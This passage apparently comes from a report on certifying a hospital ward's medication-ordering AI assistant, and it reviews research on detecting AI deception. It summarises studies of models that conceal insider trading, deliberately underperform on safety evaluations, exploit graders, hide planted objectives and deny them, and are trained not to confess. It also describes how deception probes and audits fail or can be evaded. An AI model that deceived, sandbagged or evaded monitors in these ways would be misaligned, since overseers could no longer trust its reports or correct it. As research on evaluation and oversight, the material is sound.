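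To check for a signature, the assistant only has to read one field, which a model can easily do without writing out any reasoning. If its reasoning includes "second signature present", the phrase may describe the check that led to the release, or the assistant may have written it because such phrases usually come before a release. Examiners can investigate by editing the reasoning. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks. On the ward, examiners could change the phrase to "second signature missing" and see whether the assistant still releases the order. If it does, the release did not depend on the phrase.

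### Stated confidence

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi et al., 2026) describes a model's ability to communicate its own uncertainty as epistemic transparency. For example, a nurse who asks about a rare drug interaction will want to know how sure the assistant is of its answer. More broadly, the term covers how well outsiders can see what an answer is based on and how certain the model is of it.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers, and found that they stated more confidence in fabricated answers than in correct ones. Stated confidence distinguished correct answers from fabricated ones with an AUC of between 0.28 and 0.36, where guessing scores 0.5.

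Mason and Anand argue that no examiner who sees only text can reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible inventions. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" If the study exists, an honest model reports its conclusion. If it doesn't, an honest model declines to answer. Suppose that we want the right response with a probability of at least 1 − ε in either case. A model that receives only the question has the same response probabilities whether or not the study exists, so it would need

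P(conclusion) + P(declining) ≥ 2(1 − ε)

The probabilities of different responses can't add up to more than 1, so ε must be at least 0.5. In at least one of the two cases, the model gives the wrong response half the time or more.

This proof treats the model as fixed, but a real study usually leaves traces in the training data, so a model trained in a world without the study would be different. The result matters most for facts that training could not have supplied, such as which drugs are in the ward's cupboard this morning.

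Giving the model documents to consult removes that obstacle, but the model still has to learn to use them honestly. Mason and Anand's second theorem concerns a supervisor with limited resources for checking. If checking a plausible citation takes more resources than the supervisor has, the supervisor sees the same thing whether the citation is real or invented, and gives the same reward. Training then can't teach the model the difference. Adding reviewers doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on. Mason and Anand verified the proofs with the proof checker Lean, so the conclusions follow from the definitions. They acknowledge that their argument for applying those definitions to real models is informal.

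The assumption about how hard answers are to check matters most to a certifier. It fails for dose conversions, which a short program can check. Even for free-text advice, examiners can thoroughly investigate a random sample of answers and bound how often the assistant invents things. The theorem applies where establishing the truth is impractical, or where a nurse has to judge a particular answer on the spot.

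Stated confidence can also be useful even when it is inverted, as it was in these models. An examiner who knew this could treat high confidence as a warning, which would turn an AUC of 0.28 into 0.72. But further training could remove or reverse the pattern, so the examiner would have to measure it again for each model.

### Token probabilities

Mason and Anand propose that developers export more than text: the probabilities behind each token, statistics on the model's attention, and pointers to any sources it retrieved. Their main experiment uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

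H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

In the earlier example, where "mg", "ml" and "mcg" had probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, H is about 0.83. If the model gave "mg" 98 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, H would be about 0.11. Exporting these values added about 2.4 per cent to the cost of running the models. Mason and Anand argue that a model can learn to sound confident more easily than it can learn to put high probability on wrong tokens, because ordinary training penalises the latter. They leave open whether a developer could deliberately train a model to put high probability on wrong tokens.

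They tested four small models on 200 questions, half of which had no correct answer. Entropy separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.757. They then used it to choose which answers to check, with the following results:

| Share of answers checked | Chosen at random (calculated) | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Entropy, plus looking up citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% right | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
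| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Without checking, 75.8 per cent of the responses were right. The random column assumes that reviewers correct every error in the responses they check. Entropy beats answer length by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, a useful gain for anyone deciding which responses to review. But even with the best method, about 8 per cent of responses were still wrong after reviewers had checked 30 per cent of all responses, so the method can't support a certificate that the answers are reliable. On five other models, some much larger, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

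Mason and Anand also describe inventions inconsistently, as having low entropy in some places and high entropy in others. Before using entropy as a signal, an examiner would have to establish whether inventions have low or high entropy for the model and type of question at hand.

Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to choose certain words, not how likely the statement is to be true. A model that splits its probability between "mcg" and "micrograms" has high entropy, even though the dose is the same either way. A model that has thoroughly learned a false fact will repeat it with low entropy. Invented citations also tend to have low entropy, because a plausible author and year are easy to produce. So does a well-practised "I don't know". Somebody has to look up Dr Yamamoto's study to find out whether it exists, because a model that has only the question will produce the same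 probabilities, and therefore the same entropy, whether it exists or not.

Averages can also mislead. Lucas and colleagues summarise a reply by the mean of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose a ten-token reply contains nine routine tokens with a probability of 0.99 and a unit with a probability of 0.5. The mean log-probability is about −0.078, equivalent to a typical token probability of 0.92. The reply looks safe overall, although the model was very uncertain about the unit. One remedy, which Mason and Anand credit to Kuhn and colleagues, is to sample several replies and group them by meaning. This handles differences in wording, but the model will still appear certain if it makes the same error every time.

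### Confessions

A model might give a more accurate account afterwards if admitting a fault did not reduce its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking on this principle. In response to a system message, the model follows its answer with a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model keeps that reward even if it admits that it cheated.

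In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, and reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. Read literally, that is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. A certifier needs to know the share of violations that went unconfessed, which can't be calculated without knowing how often the model broke instructions. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model broke them in half of all cases, and 44 per cent if it broke them in a tenth.

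OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed in nearly all cases where it had not complied. Confessions worked even when the model had answered with no written reasoning, which makes them attractive as written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not apply the training at large scale.

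Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not identified its mistake. That is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but less so about whether confessions would reveal breaches of the signature rule. An assistant that treats pharmacy notes as a sign of approval may not report a breach, because it has interpreted the notes as satisfying the rule.

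The training also doesn't require anyone to know whether the model complied. According to OpenAI, it works anyway because a true account, backed by evidence, is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one. This is plausible for word counts, which the grader can check against the letter. It is less convincing for the cause of a release, since the grader may be unable to tell a true account from a plausible false one, much as in Mason and Anand's second theorem.

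Examiners could measure the problem with a version of the hint experiment. They would test unsigned orders with and without added notes and select those that the assistant releases only when the notes are there. Examiners would know that the notes caused these releases, so they could ask the assistant for a confession and count how often it mentions the notes. If it mentioned them in all of 300 independent cases, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1 per cent for violations of that kind.

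## Can activations show what a model is doing?

Even a confession that always mentioned the notes would be text that the assistant had learned to produce. Examiners who can record activations can look at the computation behind a release instead. Activations are unlabelled numbers, so examiners need a way to connect them to a fact such as a missing signature. A linear probe tests whether the activations contain that fact, and activation patching tests whether changing them changes the output.

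### Linear probes

Probing predates today's chat services. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of work between 2016 and 2019 in which researchers tested whether a layer's activations contained facts such as the length of a sentence.

A linear probe multiplies each activation in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. For the second signature on an order, the formula is:

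P(signature) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The h values are the activations at one layer and one token, and the examiners fit the weights w and the constant b. Suppose there are only three activations (2, −1 and 0.5), their weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and b is −0.5. The total is 0.6, which gives a probability of about 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies the order as signed. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

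To fit the weights, the examiners might take 2,000 orders, half of them with a second signature, run each through the assistant and record the vector at the chosen layer. They can then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separate the two groups. A simpler method is to subtract the average vector for orders without a second signature from the average for orders with one, and use the difference as the weights. Either way, the examiners then test the probe on orders not used in the fitting.

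The choice of orders determines what the probe detects. Signatures and notes go together on this ward, so a probe fitted to ordinary orders might detect notes instead of signatures. The examiners therefore need orders that have one without the other.

A held-out test can also be too easy. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two leaks in their first experiments. Item numbers in the prompts correlated with the right answer, and the same requests appeared in both the training and the test data. They later ran a separate study that fixed the numbering and held out whole groups of related requests. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) goes further by leaving one type of error at a time out of the training data, to test whether the probe still detects it. The ward's examiners could likewise leave children's orders out of the training data and then test the probe on them.

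Suppose the probe passes these tests and identifies signed orders 99 per cent of the time. The examiners have learned that the assistant's activations contain information about the signature, which is unsurprising because the signature was in the text. An assistant that releases orders because of the notes might well give the same result, since its activations could contain this information without it affecting the decision.

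### Activation patching

To find out whether the assistant uses the information, examiners have to change it. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another:

1. The examiners run the assistant on a correctly signed order, which it releases, and record its activations.
2. They replace the second signer's name with an unauthorised name of the same length in tokens and run the order again. This time the assistant holds it.
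3. They repeat the second run, but at one layer and one token they overwrite the vector with the one from the first run. The remaining layers continue from there.
4. They measure how far the output moves towards release, then try other layers and tokens.

Let s be the model's score for "release" minus its score for "hold". The size of the effect is:

effect = (s after patching − s unsigned) / (s signed − s unsigned)

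If s is 4 for the signed order, −3 for the unsigned one and 2.6 after patching, the effect is 5.6/7, or 0.8, which means that copying that one vector restored 80 per cent of the difference.

Patching the tokens of a name at the start of the network is the same as editing the text, which a black-box examiner can also do. Patching deeper layers provides extra evidence because it lets examiners trace how the signature field affects the decision. They may find, for instance, that most of the effect passes through one vector at the last token. They can then check whether adding notes moves that vector in the same direction. If it does, the notes feed into the decision, which would be a warning even if no test order had yet gone out because of them.

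A patching result holds for the orders compared, and the copied vector carries over everything that differs between the two runs at that point. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the model may carry the same information by another route. Results can also depend on the method. Li and colleagues tested whether three ways of intervening on activations ranked the effects similarly in four families of models. The methods failed this test in every family.

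The weights that detect a property best may not be the ones that influence the output most. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of averages on a small Llama model. For deception, logistic regression was better at detecting the behaviour, while adding the difference of averages to the activations was better at producing it. For sycophancy (deferring to a user's false belief), the pattern reversed. An examiner who has a good probe for signatures therefore still has to test whether its direction affects the output.

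### Probes for deception

Much of the hope for probes in safety work comes from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights. According to Bajwa and Poesio, who reused the design, each training example contained a true statement with its last five words cut off. Each example had two copies, one with instructions to be honest and one with instructions to be deceptive. The probe read only the activations on the statement's words, which were identical in both copies, so it had to rely on how the instructions had changed those activations.

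Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tried the probe on quite different cases, including a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reconstructs the trading scenario, in which the model manages a firm's portfolio and has inside information. The model has been told that management would not approve of trading on this information, and it later has to answer questions about the trade.

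*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe, which caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. That rate was measured on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest answer to an awkward question. However, Bajwa and Poesio report that the probe separated deceptive from honest responses about as well.

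Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at UK AISI and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe detected 73.2 per cent of deceptive responses at a 1 per cent false positive rate, fewer than first reported. The correction doesn't affect the AUCs, because they don't depend on a threshold.

Probes now exist for much larger models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half containing a statement that contradicted something established earlier in the conversation. They used these to train probes on open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.5. They then monitored agents that had a hidden side task. After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the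 replies "Yes" and "No".

On Qwen3.5 the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a stricter threshold: with 1 per cent false positives, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in question than a monitor built on Kimi K3. These comparisons somewhat favour the probes, since the monitors could not read the agents' written reasoning. The agents had also been told to pursue the side task, and an agent that forms such a plan by itself might have different activations.

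In another of their experiments, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, in transcripts with the same structure. One denial was true and the other was a lie, and nobody could tell which from the text. The probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, detecting 94 per cent of the lies with a 3 per cent false-alarm rate. Outputs that look the same can therefore come with measurably different activations, which supports the argument for examining a model's internals when certifying it.

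Examiners may not need all the activations, however. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. Across eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. An examiner with grey-box access could therefore have done about as well on the typical model. Both methods require someone to name the goal first, and it is harder to find a goal that nobody has guessed.

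### When deception is rare

Even the original figures, with 95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false positives, produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is deceptive. A million responses would then divide as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 0.94 per cent. With the corrected detection rate of 73.2 per cent, that share falls to about 0.73 per cent. For half the alarms to be correct, the probe would have to keep its 95 per cent detection rate while flagging only about one in 10,500 honest responses.

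Probes tend to detect far fewer cases at stricter thresholds, which may not be apparent from the AUC. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified claims with an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified runs at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, only about one alarm in 530 would be correct at the stricter setting. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts produced by Gemini, so it monitored Gemini's text and revealed nothing about Gemini's activations.

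The harm from false alarms depends on how the hospital handles flagged responses. If it blocked them all automatically, nearly all the blocked responses would be honest. If a pharmacist reviewed them instead, the extra work would be modest. At 500 orders a day, the probe would raise about five false alarms daily, and a deceptive response would occur about once every 20 days. The pharmacist would catch 95 per cent of the deceptive responses, provided that checking an order reveals the deception.

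Counting alarms is a poor way to certify that deception is rare. If the false-positive rate on the ward were 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, a million responses would produce about 1,000 extra alarms, ten times the number of deceptive responses. The examiners would need to know the false-positive rate far more precisely than a test on general chat could establish.

### Recognising a danger and acting on it

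A probe can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests scores the request at 0.998. A second probe, trained to predict whether the answer will be unsafe, gives 0.069, and the model refuses. A certifier who used the first probe to judge the model's behaviour would have classed a safe refusal as unsafe.

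The second probe shows that activations can predict a model's behaviour when the training labels describe behaviour. It reached an AUC of 0.983 before the model began its answer, and 0.973 on harmful requests alone. On three other models, its AUC was between 0.889 and 0.938.

It is less clear whether such readings reveal anything that the model's written response does not. In earlier tests by Li and colleagues, probes beat a simple search for refusal phrases by 0.385 in AUC, but trailed the best classifier of the written response by 0.010. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing the monitors with the model's behaviour at the same false-alarm rate.

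Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to find out why some reasoning models answer harmful requests. They trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones, then applied it at each token from the prompt to the end of the written reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop.

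Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models intended to refuse and then suppressed the intention. But the probe may have detected the topic rather than an intention to refuse, because every refusal in their training data concerned a harmful topic and every ordinary reply a harmless one. In that case, the high score would mean only that the model had recognised a harmful request, as in the domestic violence example.

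Yin and colleagues' interventions are stronger evidence that something inside the model suppresses refusals. They looked for attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention operation) that lowered the refusal score. Switching off a few of these heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10 per cent. Stopping the reasoning early also made the models refuse more often. They caution that switching off heads can harm other abilities, and that models partly repair such damage. *First Token Matters* (2026) places a similar loss of refusal at the start of the reasoning, where the deeper layers favour openings such as "Okay" whether or not the final answer is harmful.

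Seth and Sankarapu, who want audits to include evidence from probes and patching, cite the collapse as a safety-relevant state "entirely invisible to output observation". They place it in the middle of the reasoning, although Yin and colleagues found it at the end. An ordinary test would still catch the harmful answer. The activations give a clue to the cause, which can help developers fix the model. Yin and colleagues retrained two models on just 700 examples, chosen because the refusal score fell furthest on them. On one benchmark, harmful answers fell from about 32 to 5 per cent for one model and from about 31 to 3 per cent for the other.

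In a clinical study, *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a lead is enough to correct a model's mistakes. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2 per cent, but the model's written advice flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1 per cent. Basu and colleagues describe the difference of 53 percentage points as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

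This number is the difference between the probe's AUC, which measures how well it ranks pairs of cases, and the share of hazards that the model flagged, which was 45.1 per cent. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96 per cent of the cases correctly, and the written advice about 70 per cent. Part of the remaining gap arises because the program that scored the advice searched for set phrases and missed some valid warnings. With a better scoring program, the measured share of hazards flagged rose to 72.9 per cent, and the gap as Basu and colleagues calculate it fell to 25 points.

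The probe's score may also overstate the model's medical knowledge. One physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the hazards, while the other half were real patient messages and contained only 12 hazards. A classifier that could only tell which half a case came from would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe also reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. Some of what it detected may therefore have been style or vocabulary. The probe was also trained on the physicians' judgements of other cases in the set, whereas the model was given a general instruction.

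Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the model's missed hazards by changing its activations. Their most successful method added a vector that separated caught hazards from missed ones. At its highest strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. Another method found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards but changed no outputs. The method they call activation patching also added an averaged direction instead of copying activations between two runs, so the study does not show how well such copying would have worked.

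Opponents of mandatory internal evidence see the gap as a warning. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites it to argue that understanding a model may not translate into action, and that approval should rest on checks of a specific use. In one passage, the paper describes the 53 points as a gap between representations and "output correction", which is inaccurate because the figure compares a probe with uncorrected advice. The failed corrections support the paper's argument better, as does the fact that a certifier who relied on the probe would have approved a model that missed at least a quarter of the hazards.

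The other side can accept all of that and still find the gap useful. If a model can represent a hazard without acting on it, poor outputs don't prove that it lacks the information, and developers may be able to train it to use what it has. Basu and colleagues also suggest running the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. For that, a hospital would only need to measure the monitor's error rate on its own patients, not explain how the model reaches its advice.

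The result counts against using a probe alone to certify that an assistant follows the signature rule. The assistant may release an order even when its activations register that the signature is missing. To show that the assistant uses the signature, an evaluator has to change the order or the activations and check that the decision changes accordingly.

### What a probe has learned to read

Most training examples for deception probes are staged, because models seldom deceive spontaneously and researchers need to know which responses are lies. A probe can then learn to detect a side effect of the staging instead of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models play characters such as a flat-earther. True and false answers followed the same character instructions, so a probe couldn't use the instructions to tell them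 apart. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on truncated facts scored an AUC of 0.438, slightly worse than guessing, while another of their probes, trained on role-play, scored 0.819.

In a further test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The two probes scored 0.170 and 0.393, so they tended to rate the wrong answer as more honest. Such a probe would be dangerous to rely on in the ward, where the hospital needs to distinguish an assistant that obeys a rule from one that merely produces compliant text.

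Better training examples solved much of this problem. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts and on questions for which the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the character test and 1.000 on the formatting test. An earlier probe trained on 129,776 responses had scored only 0.032 on formatting, so what varies within a dataset seems to matter more than its size. The new probe has an advantage on the formatting test because the researchers built its training data to remove that confusion, and they expect that others remain.

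Lie detectors have given conflicting results in new settings. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open-weight models and found that prompted lies were easier to detect in the more capable ones. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held the belief. On these models, the older probe and a detector based on token probabilities did about as well as guessing. A new probe, which reads the reply to "Did you lie?", had an accuracy of 65 per cent, averaged over lies and honest replies. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

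Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight such models, seven of them from the earlier work, and reported AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five. They used larger probes and far more training data. They also kept only the lies that a monitor could confirm from the written reasoning, which may have left them with clearer cases. Their results show that the earlier failure was not inherent in probing, though the other three models still scored lower.

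One of their own models shows a limit of the probe that better training data may not remove. The model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, behaves normally for customers on a free plan, and denies having the goal to both. The probe caught 94 per cent of the denials to business customers at 2 per cent false positives, but only 2 per cent of the denials to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role for free customers, in a sense doesn't believe it has the goal. An examiner who used the probe only on a free account would find almost no sign of deception, even though the model misleads paying customers. Choosing representative conditions is therefore as important for probes as for tests of outputs.

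Further training can also change what a probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites experiments in which probes' average AUC outside their original subject fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though nobody had trained the models to evade the probes. The paper argues that such probes may never have measured truth. If a model always gives the prescribed answer in the training examples, and that answer is always true, the labels for "true" and "prescribed" are the same. In deceptive settings the labels are opposite, so a probe that scores 0.376 as a detector of truth scores 0.624 as a detector of the prescribed answer. If so, the information about truth may still be in the activations, but examiners need different examples to find it.

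Deliberate evasion is a separate risk. Li and colleagues reversed their probes' rankings in all ten configurations they tested by making small changes to activations, chosen to mislead the probes. A user who can only type prompts can't edit activations this way, but a developer who rewarded a model for low probe scores might teach it to produce activations that the probe misreads, much as penalties on written reasoning can teach a model to leave things out. For the ward assistant, examiners would have to keep their probe out of training and remeasure its error rates after every update, on new orders in which signatures and notes vary separately.

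## Can inspection show that a hidden objective is absent?

The examiners could build a probe for signatures because the hospital had told them that signatures matter, and because they could collect orders with and without one. Suppose the hospital also wants to know that its assistant has no hidden objective. The assistant might favour one manufacturer's drugs, or play down side effects because training happened to reward that. Nobody can list every possible hidden objective, so the examiners have to search without knowing what they are looking for. Finding nothing is evidence that the assistant has no hidden objective only to the extent that the search would have found one.

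### What a clean search is worth

Let m be the chance that the search misses a hidden objective that exists, and a the chance that it raises a false alarm on a model that has none. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of a clean search:

odds of a hidden objective afterwards = odds before × m / (1 − a)

If the examiners start with a 10 per cent suspicion, the odds are 1 to 9. A search that misses half of all hidden objectives, and never raises a false alarm, reduces them to 1 to 18, or about 5.3 per cent. Other detection rates give the following results, again with no false alarms:

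| Chance of finding an objective that exists | Suspicion after a clean search, starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% | 0.78% |
| 58% | 4.5% | 0.42% |
| 91% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

False alarms also make a clean result weaker evidence. If the search with a 58 per cent detection rate also flagged 30 per cent of models without a hidden objective, a clean result would leave the probability of a hidden objective at about 6.3 per cent instead of 4.5.

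Repeating a search helps only if it can find objectives that earlier searches missed. Three independent searches that each find 58 per cent of objectives would together miss about 7 per cent. If all three found nothing, a 10 per cent probability of a hidden objective would fall to 0.8 per cent. But if the method always finds the same half of all possible objectives and never finds the other half, the first clean search lowers the probability to 5.3 per cent and further searches don't change it.

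As with long failure-free test runs, the conclusion depends heavily on what the examiner believed beforehand, and nobody has good data for that. Researchers can at least try to measure the detection rate.

### Planting an objective and looking for it

One way to measure how well inspection finds hidden objectives is to plant one in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the objective got into the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5.

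Training gave the model its hidden objective in two stages. The model first trained on text that included invented documents about a fake Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The preferences ranged from harmless ones, such as liking chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. The objective was to do whatever the model believed a reward model would score highly.

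*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but it gives a very imprecise estimate of the detection rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams also examined the same model, so the game provides little evidence about other objectives.

The human teams' success seems to have depended mainly on access to the training data, rather than on tools that read the model's internals. Bricken and colleagues later gave the same model to automated auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these auditors succeeded with an internal tool called a sparse autoencoder when it had been trained on the model's training data, but failed when it had been trained on text without the invented documents. The tool may therefore have worked largely as an indirect way of searching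 the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success at the task "crucially relied" on access to the training data. Because Bricken and colleagues' comparison used automated auditors, it is weaker evidence about why the human teams succeeded.

The data may be less helpful in a real audit. Somebody had written documents that spelled out this model's objective, and an auditor could find them almost at once by searching for "reward model". An objective that arose by accident from thousands of ordinary examples might have no such document.

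### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and they can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with planted behaviours and an automated auditor to investigate them. The 14 behaviours include constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. All four were also trained not to confess, with a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

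The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was correct.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
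| Model writes the user's next message, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the model's reply, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The most useful tools needed no access to activations, but they do need control over the exact text that goes into the model. An ordinary chat service may not give that control, so a hospital using a public product may be unable to run even these "black-box" tools.

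Tools that read or changed activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. The hardest models had learned from conversations and then had the stronger training. On these, the auditor succeeded in 22.2 per cent of its attempts, averaged over the tools, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

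More information sometimes made the auditor perform worse because it followed false leads. When the researchers changed a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on those. In other cases the auditor had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. An internal tool flagged features related to the format of such problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

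These success rates probably overstate what a certifier could achieve with the same auditor. The auditor submits ten guesses about every model, and a program with access to the correct answer checks for a match. It would also submit ten guesses about a model with no planted behaviour, and somebody would have to decide that all ten were wrong. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the results contain no false-alarm rate, and without one nobody can say how strongly a clean search by this auditor would indicate that a hidden objective is absent. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available at the end of 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better auditors to make better use of their tools.

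Detection also depends on how openly a model misbehaves. Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. Later that year, the same kind of audit gave no warning of how Mythos 5 would behave in the cybersecurity incidents.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe needs a named property and labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs neither, which makes it attractive for a search of this kind. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions v₁, v₂ and so on in activation space, and rewrites each activation vector h as a combination of a few of them:

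h ≈ b + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

Here b is a constant vector and the c values are strengths, nearly all of them zero for any one activation. In a simple version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Suppose the activation is (1.4, 1.4) and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The network could use the first two at strength 1.4 each, for a total of 2.8, or the third alone at strength 2. Both options reproduce the activation exactly, but using the single direction gives a lower penalty.

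Each direction is a candidate feature. An examiner or another model reads the passages on which it is strongest and gives it a label, such as "missing signature". Examiners hope this will reveal features they didn't think to look for, which might include one for a drug company's name that is active on orders that don't mention the company.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, which is far too many to read in practice, and many of them concern grammar or particular words. One remedy is to average the model's activations over a whole message before splitting them into features. In one example, a model wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. Features computed token by token mostly concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest averaged feature related to wrong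 answers in number puzzles. A judge preferred the averaged description 77 per cent of the time, but it was worse for picking out the right message from ten (74 per cent against 95).

Simpler methods have done better than sparse autoencoders where researchers already knew what they wanted to find. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, had predicted that a probe built on a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. The team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this prediction was largely wrong. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work, Neel Nanda says that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes and adding a fixed vector for detecting or changing a known concept. He rates them highly for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought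 of.

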